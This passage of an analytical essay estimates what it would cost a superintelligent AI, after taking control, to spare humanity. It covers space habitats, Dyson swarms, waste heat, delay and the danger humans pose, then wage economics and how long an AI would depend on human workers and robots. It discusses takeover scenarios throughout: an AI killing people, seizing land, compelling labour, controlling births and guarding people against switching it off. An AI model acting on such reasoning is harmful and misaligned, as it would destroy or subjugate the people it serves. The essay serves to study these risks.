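| Scans of all brains | 130 grams | 10⁻²⁶ | None while stored | 0 |
| 500 people in a habitat | 5,000 tonnes | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 50 kilowatts | 10⁻²² |
| Everyone in habitats, at 10 tonnes each | 80 billion tonnes | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Everyone in habitats, at 50 tonnes each | 400 billion tonnes | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
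| Everyone on an intact Earth | 6 × 10²¹ tonnes | About half | 170 million gigawatts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The power figures for habitats cover only what human bodies use. The figure for Earth is all the sunlight that reaches it.

Leaving people where they are therefore requires an AI to give up far more than any other option in the table. Turchin accepts this, and says that the Earth is doomed if an AI is in a hurry to build something huge around the Sun. He still advises the AI to leave the planet alone, because it may hold unique information and because its strong gravity makes mining it less efficient than mining asteroids. But gravity would protect the Earth only while energy was scarce. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes about seven times as much energy as lifting it off Mercury, but pulling the whole Earth apart would take only about a week of the Sun's output.

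An AI with a very weak reason to keep people might choose a way that uses fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, says it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He guesses that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all the resources the AI will ever reach, and that keeping people only as software might take a trillionth or less.

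### Sunlight

An AI could also kill everyone without touching the Earth, by taking the Sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors, out of the planet Mercury. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn it into large, thin mirrors. The mirrors focus sunlight on generators, which send power back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

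"Eternity in Six Hours" describes dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors. It assumes that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into launching material at 9 megajoules per kilogram, and that half of the material is suitable for collectors. On these figures, one square kilometre of mirrors can launch enough material in a year to make about 135 more. Growth is slower than this because the paper also allows five years to process each batch and put it in orbit. Even so, dismantling Mercury takes only 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. If each batch took six months and the other assumptions stayed the same, it would take about five years.

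A swarm could grow more slowly than this. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* proposes one around Mars that would take fifty years to match the world's 2019 power use, whereas the finished Mercury swarm would supply trillions of times as much. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows so fast because automated factories help build more factories. If that feedback failed, people on Earth would have much longer, but a superintelligence is the builder most likely to make it work.

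A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would lie inside the Earth's orbit and block nearly all of the Earth's sunlight. People would notice little change for most of the 31 years. The light would then fade over the last few years, crops would fail, and the land would freeze within months after the swarm was complete.

The AI could prevent this by letting the Earth's share of the light through. If the Sun were a point, the patch of the swarm directly between it and the Earth would make up about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the whole. As the Earth moved along its orbit, the patch would sweep out a ring covering about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm. The AI could leave the ring permanently empty and lose that share of its collectors, or have collectors move aside as the patch passed. The second option would lose only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm, but the moving collectors would need engines, fuel and sensors.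 Armstrong and Sandberg expect collectors to make small course corrections anyway to avoid hitting each other, so some of this equipment would already be on board.

The AI would actually have to give up more sunlight than this, because the Sun is 1.4 million kilometres wide and a collector in front of any part of it casts some shade on the Earth. To let all the light through, the patch would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance. It would then take up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, and the permanent ring would take up about 0.7 percent. The AI could recover most of this light with extra collectors farther out, placed to catch light that passed through the gap but would miss the Earth. Keeping the permanent ring clear would also take continuing work, because anything in free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on every circuit. The AI would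 have to time those crossings or push collectors out of the way.

The AI would also have to deal with heat. Collectors and the machines they power give off most of the captured energy as infrared radiation. If a full swarm at Mercury's distance released all of it evenly, the Earth would receive about as much infrared energy as sunlight through the gap, and would warm by tens of degrees. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) studied designs made of solar cells, which work well only if they stay cool. It found that life on Earth could continue only if such a structure extended beyond the Earth's orbit, and that even then people would need some way to control the planet's temperature.

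Peters also describes a partial sphere, a little over twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is, that would capture 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. Giving up the other 96 percent would be a very large loss, but not all of it is for the Earth's sake. Peters chose this design partly because the Solar System has a limited supply of suitable material. An AI could use mirrors and heat engines that tolerate higher temperatures, and point their radiators away from the Earth.

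### Lost time

Greenblatt thinks the biggest drawback for the AI of keeping people alive would be a delay to its early industrial growth. All the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated that if a civilisation's energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, its waste heat will make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The result is the same whether the energy comes from starlight, nuclear power or fossil fuels.

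An AI's industry could reach that limit much sooner. If its power use started at the world's 2019 level and doubled every year, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 1 degree after seven years and roughly 10 degrees after ten. To keep the planet habitable, the AI would have to slow its growth on Earth until it could grow in space. It would move into space eventually anyway, so it would lose only some time by having to move early to spare people.

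Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that this delay would be closer to a month than a year. He adds that it would be hours or days on the views common at MIRI, which he finds implausible. Greenblatt says the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Christiano puts the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt shows a calculation for these guesses.

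Armstrong and Sandberg's work provides a check on these estimates. The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. They calculate that probes launched today at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, the farthest some 13 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the AI would lose about 2 parts in 10 billion of its reachable resources per year, or roughly one galaxy. A month's delay would lose about 2 parts in 100 billion, which supports Greenblatt's estimate.

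Such an AI should therefore care much more about whether sparing the Earth delays its first launches than about the land or sunlight it would give up. If those galaxies have as many stars as ours, every second of delay puts several thousand stars out of reach, while the Solar System has only one. Soares points out in the post that burning the Earth's plants and animals for fuel might speed up those launches, though Christiano considers this gain negligible compared with the delay from keeping the Earth habitable.

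The delay would matter more to an impatient AI. If it discounted the future by 5 percent a year, it would lose about 0.4 percent of everything it values by waiting a month, some 200 million times the share of galaxies lost to the delay. But Greenblatt thinks impatience makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from power it will hold mostly in the future, and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

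If AIs are competing, even a short delay could put one far behind. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival's industry is then twice as large, so the first AI's share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. Together they have lost almost nothing, since most of the universe is still there to take. But each risks losing out to the other if it pauses alone, and Christiano thinks conflict of this kind is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

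### The danger that people pose

People might also try to switch the AI off. Turchin thinks this would be a billion times worse for an early AI than going without their atoms, so the threat from people would influence its decision much more than its need for material. Soares is more concerned that a civilisation that has just made one superintelligence may be able to make another, which could threaten the first even though no human army could harm it. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than securing all its infrastructure against such a rival, or monitoring people who were trying to escape detection.

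Turchin replies that if an AI attempted mass killing, people would fight back and be more likely to destroy it. He thinks an AI should instead make itself indestructible by building a nanotechnology industry that no human weapon could affect. Once it was safe, it would have no reason to kill anyone. Until then it could trade with people, who would give it almost anything in return for treatments that stopped ageing.

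This is a strong reply about human weapons, but the AI would also have to stop people from building a second superintelligence. Another comment on Soares's post argues that the AI could do this with several superintelligent police officers for every human, which would not take much energy compared with what the human's own body uses. If each person's guards ran on 100 watts in total, guarding and feeding everyone would take 1.6 terawatts, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

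Christiano estimates that a moderately advanced AI civilisation could bring the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. Even with such precautions, danger from humans could be the largest expected loss from keeping them alive, because the other losses are also tiny. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is an expected loss of a billionth of everything, about five times the loss from a year's delay. The expected loss would be smaller if the worst people could do was cause a nuisance, or if the AI guarded them more closely.

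An AI would have to weigh the danger of sparing people against the danger of attacking them. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of ending in the AI's destruction, and leaving people alone has a 3 percent chance of producing a successful rival, the AI is safer leaving them alone. Greenblatt points out that sparing people may also help an AI keep human allies during a takeover. But he expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would find it harder to secure power without killing.

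### Why the costs fall as an AI grows

The energy from burning Earth's living things could be valuable to an early AI but negligible to a mature one. Soares recalls, without having checked recently, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. Across all the land on Earth, that comes to about 2.6 × 10²² joules, enough to run an AI for 45 years if it used as much power as the world did in 2019. A complete Dyson swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would receive that much energy in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

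Sparing humans would also be harder for an early AI than for a mature one in other ways. Turchin notes that human bodies contain carbon that an early AI could easily use as fuel or as building material for tiny machines, before it had access to better sources. An early AI also could not move everyone off Earth, because it would have to launch a habitat weighing as much as about fifty years of the world's steel production. It would have to keep the planet habitable while it was most vulnerable to delay and human interference. A mature AI would already have its industry in space, where it could grow without heating the Earth and where people could not reach it.

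But Turchin goes too far when he says that human atoms lose their value as the AI gains resources. They become a smaller share of what it owns, but a paperclip maximiser values each additional paperclip as much as the last. If a paperclip weighs a gram, sparing the 100 billion tonnes in his habitats means giving up 10¹⁷ paperclips, and that loss matters just as much to the AI however many galaxies it has already turned into paperclips. Having more resources reduces what the AI gives up by sparing people only where it removes a real loss, such as a delay or a threat.

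An early AI would also have to spare people while keeping them alive still took a lot of resources, because a later fall in the resources needed can't help anyone it has already killed. It would gain little by looking ahead to a time when sparing them will take few resources. It could, however, kill most people and keep a few hundred, whose habitat would weigh only about as much as a few large trains.

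### Why a tiny cost still needs a reason

Suppose that sparing everyone takes a billionth of all the resources an AI will ever have, including losses from delay and danger. The AI then has enough reason to spare them if doing so improves its prospects by more than a billionth. Turchin claims that humans hold 1 percent of the utility of everything an AI could have. If so, they are worth 10 million times what it takes to spare them, and he would still be right to recommend sparing them if his estimate were a million times too high. Beyond survival, he wants an AI to devote a millionth of its resources to benevolence, which is 100,000 times what he calculates for the habitats. If the AI controlled a galaxy, that would give people the energy of 100,000 stars.

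Because keeping humans alive would take few resources, small reasons against it can be decisive too. If keeping them added two billionths to the AI's risk of losing everything, that would outweigh a benefit worth one billionth of everything it has. Christiano concludes that even tiny preferences about humans, for or against, would matter more than the resources humans use. The AI's choice is therefore hard to predict, because it would depend on small features of its goals and beliefs that nobody can yet measure.

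An optimiser that gains nothing by sparing people will not give up even a tiny amount of resources to do so. Turchin calls the value of human atoms to an AI "infinitely small", but by his own figures it is only very small, so the optimiser would still lose something by sparing people. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a billionaire who won't part with $77. He grants that an AI could keep all of humanity alive on a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, but argues that whether it would do so depends on whether it wants to, not on the size of the Solar System.

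## Whether human work could pay for human upkeep

People might use very few of an AI's resources and still not be worth keeping, if their work produced even less. Trade does not rule this out. Ricardo showed that two producers with different relative costs can both gain by trading, but the gain may be too small to live on.

### A wage in energy

Suppose an AI wants a job done that would take a person ten hours. A machine could do it for 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh), including a share of the energy used to build the machine, so the AI will pay a person at most 1 kWh. If they agree on 0.9 kWh, the AI saves 0.1 kWh and the person earns 0.9 kWh, so both gain. But a body running on 100 watts uses 2.4 kWh a day, so the person is still 1.5 kWh short for the day and will starve without other income.

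If the machine needed 3 kWh for a day's work, the wage could cover the energy a person's body uses, but not the energy lost in making the food. Crops store only about 1 percent of the sunlight they receive, so a day's food takes about 240 kWh of sunlight. If the AI could turn a third of that light into useful energy, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for their Dyson swarm, feeding one person would mean giving up 80 kWh a day. A person could live on their wage only if the machine needed at least 80 kWh for a day's work.

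Even 80 kWh is enough only for an adult who works every day. Someone who works on half the days of their life, because of childhood, illness and old age, has to earn two days' upkeep, or 160 kWh, on each day they work. Employing a person can also waste materials and time. Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that an AI could make better products from the same materials, and could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person.

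In general, people can live on their work only if

f × (min(V, cₛ) − m) ≥ cₕ

where V, *c*ₛ and *c*ₕ are again the value of the work, the cost of the best substitute and the cost of upkeep, now measured per day, *m* is the extra cost of using a person, and *f* is the share of days on which the person works. If *f* is one half, *m* is 5 kWh and *c*ₕ is 80 kWh, the work has to be worth at least 165 kWh a day, and a machine has to need at least that much to do it. Housing and medicine would raise the figure further.

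### Wages when machines can do every job

Economists have studied what happens to wages as machines become able to do all human work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. In this model, people can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

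As long as enough tasks require people, labour is scarce and automation can raise wages. Once too few such tasks remain to employ everyone, some people have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there are always enough harder tasks left, and investment keeps pace with automation, wages can rise forever. In a simulation where machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. The economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years instead, wages collapse after about three.

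With the parameters Korinek and Suh use, the wage falls 64 percent, from about 1.4 units to 0.5. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because they assume for simplicity that one unit of capital does as much as one worker at every task a machine can do.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work (such as producing energy), which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work (such as crafts or live performance), which need not. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with the rest of the economy. This is consistent with Ricardo's law. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one may make both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices at which the two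 partners trade.

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but only because their pay is too low to justify using computing power to replace them. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all computers together might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ operations per second each, eight billion brains would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to that total.

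Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that an AI would trade with people because its time has better uses. Restrepo's paper supports this argument because wages never reach zero. Restrepo also claims that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. The reasoning is that if a small group of workers could produce more in a zone without AI, an efficient economy would already have moved them there, so they must be producing at least as much where they are.

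### Scarce land and energy

Restrepo accepts that his argument about the zone without AI fails if production also depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. He expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he adds, people own those resources, so their combined income from work and property would still rise.

Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier conclusion when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or sunlight. The resource limits how much equipment is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces investment. Labour then stops being scarce, even if some tasks always require people. In a simulation where the resource earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. With their parameters, the wage ends at 0.14 units, compared with 0.5 without the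 fixed resource.

Matthew Barnett asks directly whether people could live on their wages, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He treats AIs as additional workers who can do everything a person can. In his model, output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (human and AI), K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow *x*-fold while land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by *x*⁻ᶜ. Suppose *c* is 0.1. A hundredfold increase in labour and capital then lowers wages by 37 percent, and it takes a ten-billionfold increase to lower them by 90 percent. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, it would make up for even the larger fall in about 230 years.

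Barnett agrees that wages may rise for many years after AI can do all work. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase about 10¹²⁹-fold, which he thinks is physically impossible. Once improvement stops, each additional AI lowers wages until they barely cover the energy that an AI uses. In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers die and the resulting shortage pushes wages back up. AIs that need less energy than people would remove that limit. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100, but these numbers don't come from the model.

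### When wages hold up

The outlook for workers is better in models where machines can only partly replace people. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now raise average wages, although labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers wages only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. If α is a third, more AI raises wages at any elasticity below 3. Barnett's AIs are perfect substitutes for human workers, so the elasticity in his case is infinite and above that threshold.

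*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour keeps a fixed share of income if machines can never do some essential physical task. If physical work earned 30 percent of income, workers would still earn 30 percent after the economy had grown a millionfold. But a superintelligence could do that task if it could design a body as capable as a human one. Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) describes a model in which AI takes over routine work and people move to problems at the frontier of knowledge, but a superintelligence would be better than people at those problems too.

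Low wages don't have to mean poverty either, as long as people own assets. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025, *Life after work*) expect full automation to make most people much richer even if wages fall below subsistence, because people also earn income from investments. But an AI that had taken control could keep all the investments, land and energy for itself. Most of the optimistic results would then no longer apply, but the limit on what human work is worth would remain.

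### What happened to horses

For a long time, new technology made horses more valuable as workers. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years, but they also created a need for horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

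The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026) puts the peak in the mid-1910s but also gives about 3 million for 1960.

"Learning (More) from Horse Employment History" shows with an example why comparative advantage did not save them:

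| | Ploughing per day | Or transport per day |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles |

The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up only 5 ton-miles of transport for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough should give the horse one acre, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's upkeep costs, the farmer is better off without the horse.

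Cheaper food did not save horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the post's author suggests in the comments that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become similarly cheaper. A post published by the World Economic Forum (2015) uses horses to challenge an argument economists often make about people, that automation lowers prices and leaves consumers with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. According to the post, this argument would have worked just as well for horses.

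Farmers did not slaughter most of the horses they stopped using. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection, even after buying machines, but an indifferent AI would have no such attachment to its former workers.

### Whether people are different from horses

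Besides arguing that people and AI are imperfect substitutes, Tabarrok thinks people will fare better than horses because people can use new technology. Food has become much cheaper, but farmers still earn a living because tractors let them produce far more. Horses can't use tractors to become more productive. He expects AI to produce many more tools that make human workers more productive.

Better tools protect wages only if they improve fast enough to offset better robots. In a simple model from the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, investors can put capital into either tools for people or robots that work alone. As robots improve, investors move capital away from the tools. If capital earns a third of the income from work done with tools, wages hold steady only if tools improve a third as fast as robots. If robots improved by 10 percent a year and tools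 by 2 percent, wages would fall by about 2 percent a year.

A reader of Tabarrok's post estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and several hundred thousand dollars, while starting another copy of an AI takes perhaps 20 minutes. The reader argued that engines' advantage over horses varied by task, but factories could quickly make more engines wherever they were even slightly better.

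Economic Forces argues that demand for human labour would disappear only if nobody bought anything that people had helped to make. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and at least 30 percent of spending on the rest pays for human work. Labour would still earn at least 4.5 percent of all income. If labour's share is 60 percent today, total wages would be at least as high as they are now once the economy had grown about 13-fold. This is a good reason to expect people to keep earning as long as the customers are human.

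### Taking the land or compelling the work

Trade benefits both sides only if each can refuse it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's model compares trading with being left alone, and so assumes that people own themselves. In the post's version of Ricardo's example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still want to divide the work efficiently, but he could take the people's land, their labour or both, and their fate would depend on what he wanted for them.

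An AI in that position would compare what people produced with what it could make from the resources that kept them alive. By the figures above, it could get 80 kWh a day by covering a person's farmland with solar collectors. If a machine needed 100 kWh a day to do the person's work, the AI would gain 20 kWh by leaving them the land and using their labour. If the machine needed only 10 kWh, the AI would lose 70 kWh by doing so. People who owned their land could live off it even if nobody wanted to employ them. Once an AI had taken the land, it would gain from keeping them only if their work was worth more to it than the land.

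Forced labour would let the AI keep more of what people produced, but would not make unproductive people worth feeding. If a machine could do a job for 100 kWh, a free worker could bargain for up to 100 kWh, while a forced one might get only the 80 kWh needed to survive. But if guarding the forced worker took 30 kWh, the total would be 110 kWh and the machine would be the better choice. A willing worker who accepted 85 kWh and needed no guard would be better than either. An AI might therefore treat its workers well if ill-treatment led to escapes, sabotage or careless work.

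The number of people the AI kept would depend on how many jobs met the condition. Suppose a machine would need more than 160 kWh a day to do each of 2 million human jobs, and less to do any other job. If people work on half the days of their lives, the AI would need about 4 million people to fill those jobs, or 0.05 percent of everyone now alive. It would have a reason to choose people with the skills that were hardest to copy, and to stop supporting them when they could no longer work. It might also control how many children they had, as farmers do with livestock. Researchers whose work depended on curiosity might have pleasant lives, while people doing routine work might get little beyond food and medicine.

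### Brains, bodies and machines

The human brain uses only about 20 watts, a fifth of what the whole body uses. Bostrom used estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain's computation, and Restrepo's range goes up to 10¹⁸. These estimates span a factor of 10,000 and imply that the brain performs between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient. The table shows how much energy chips would need to do as much computation as one brain does in ten hours.

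| Operations per second in a brain | Energy using H100s | Energy using chips 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.7 kWh | 0.0007 kWh |
| 10¹⁵ | 7 kWh | 0.007 kWh |
| 10¹⁶ | 70 kWh | 0.07 kWh |
| 10¹⁷ | 700 kWh | 0.7 kWh |
| 10¹⁸ | 7,000 kWh | 7 kWh |

Feeding a person takes 80 kWh a day by the earlier estimate. An AI that had to match the brain operation for operation would use less than that if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second or fewer, and more if it performs 10¹⁷ or more. With chips a thousand times as efficient, the AI would use less at every estimate. These figures leave out cooling, the energy that goes into making the chips, and the robot body that some jobs require.

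An AI may not need to match the brain's computation. Korinek and Suh note that a simple sum takes a computer one operation, but probably takes the brain the equivalent of billions. Vision and movement, by contrast, take a lot of computation even though people find them easy. People would probably stay competitive longest in jobs that rely on these abilities.

Humans have less of an advantage in physical strength. A person can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical power through a working day, or 0.75 kWh over ten hours. An electric motor that is 90 percent efficient can do the same work on 0.83 kWh. A machine could therefore realistically replace a day of simple human lifting and hauling using about 1 kWh, though controlling the machine is harder than powering it.

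The laws of physics allow chips to become much more energy-efficient. According to a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a computer could perform at most about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. That is roughly 250,000 times as many as an H100, and seven times the highest estimate for the brain. Nobody knows how close a real machine could get to this limit.

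A machine only as efficient as the brain would still use far less energy than a person. At 20 watts, it could do ten hours of thinking on 0.2 kWh, a twelfth of what a human body uses in a day and one four-hundredth of the 80 kWh needed to grow the food. It would not have to sleep, digest or keep warm. Barnett similarly argues in an article for Epoch AI that an AI no more energy-efficient than biology could still get more done, because it would not tire or lose concentration.

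Humans could compete on energy only if machines remained much less efficient than the brain or if food took much less energy to produce. If factories could make food from electricity at 20 percent efficiency, for example, a person's daily food would take 12 kWh instead of 80. But a mature AI that could do that could probably also build better chips.

An early AI might be short of chips even if it had plenty of energy. Restrepo puts the world's computing power at 10²¹ operations per second, based on an estimate from 2023. By his figures for the brain, that matches only 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. An AI with so little computing power could have good reason to employ humans until it had built more.

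## How long an AI would depend on human labour

An early AI would need people for physical as well as mental work. AI runs on chips, and people still mine the materials for them, maintain the factories that make them and repair the power stations that supply their electricity. Machines cannot yet do all of this work, so an AI that killed everyone today would lose the industry that keeps it running. How well this protects people depends on how long the AI needs them and how many it needs.

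### From the mine to the data centre

The chips in a data centre start out as quartz in a mine. Factories refine the quartz into silicon, slice it into thin wafers and etch circuits into them. Other factories build the finished chips into servers, and construction workers put up a building with power lines, cooling pipes and fibre-optic cables. Once the data centre is running, technicians replace parts that fail, and other crews do the same at power stations.

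Machines already do much of this work, but people deal with whatever the machines can't. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, debate how soon that could change. Lee says people are still needed for mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot may do 99 percent of such a job, but someone has to be there for the rest. If a machine in a Chilean mine jams and no robot can clear it, the mine stays shut until a person does. The workers also have to live near the mines, cables and factories, so the AI couldn't keep them all in one town.

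Workers also know things that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work much of it out from textbooks and trial and error. Unlike the people left behind in Lee's scenario, an AI could also record how the experts work while they are still there, and would then need them less.

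An AI might manage with far fewer people if it could tell them exactly what to do. Cotra suggests that a few thousand unskilled workers, with head-mounted cameras and earpieces for instructions, might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks a similar arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots can do every job, but he expects it to take tens of millions of people because the remaining jobs are so varied and spread out. Neither of them calculated their figure. Lee adds that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. So if Cotra is right, the AI might not need even those few thousand people for long.

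### How many robots there are

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates the number of robots that factories built in 2025 and how quickly output has been doubling.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
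| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robots could replace human workers most directly, and their production is growing fastest. If the trend continued, factories would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't treat this as a reliable forecast, because production is still tiny and most customers buy humanoids for research or marketing. Most of today's humanoids can do little useful work. Robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, are spreading much more slowly.

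Cotra thinks the main thing holding humanoids back is their software. If so, a better AI could put existing robots to work straight away. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal many of its own injuries. Denain and Rivière offer some support for Cotra's view by noting that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But better software won't stop a motor from wearing out, and the number of robots at work depends on how long each one lasts. Factories building 10 million humanoids a year would keep 50 million at work if each lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

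Even if someone solved the software tomorrow, it would take time to produce enough robots. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027 because they could do most manual work. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Humanoids also need precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world makes enough of these for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could worsen this shortage, because a robot with hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus might need three times as many reducers.

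By one estimate, the world could clearly be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Reaching 10 million a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. An AI that wanted to replace its human workers with robots would therefore need people to make the first few million.

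### When AI could sustain itself

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes the milestone of an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this is plausible within 5 to 10 years, and in her debate with Lee she calls it more likely than not within 10. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

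Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid robot that can do everything a person can and the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones that an AI would need. He bases this forecast on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still take years to replace most taxi drivers.

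Cotra expects AI itself to speed up this process. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with her, she thinks AI will be better than the best humans at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Such an AI could design robots, plan factories and solve supply chain problems. It might also invent small self-replicating machines, based partly on biology, that would not need the present chain of mines and factories. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find a way, but thinks such a new technology could take decades.

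*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how physical industry might grow once AI can do all cognitive work. AI would first direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robots and their factories could double about once a year. Nanotechnology might later make growth faster still. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) discusses the case for doubling every week and how far natural resources would limit growth.

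Ten million robots would become a billion in less than seven years if their number doubled every year, and in less than seven weeks if it doubled every week. Denain and Rivière give much lower production figures, partly because they assume that human managers and workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots, though they expect such robots to matter a great deal after the first few waves of production.

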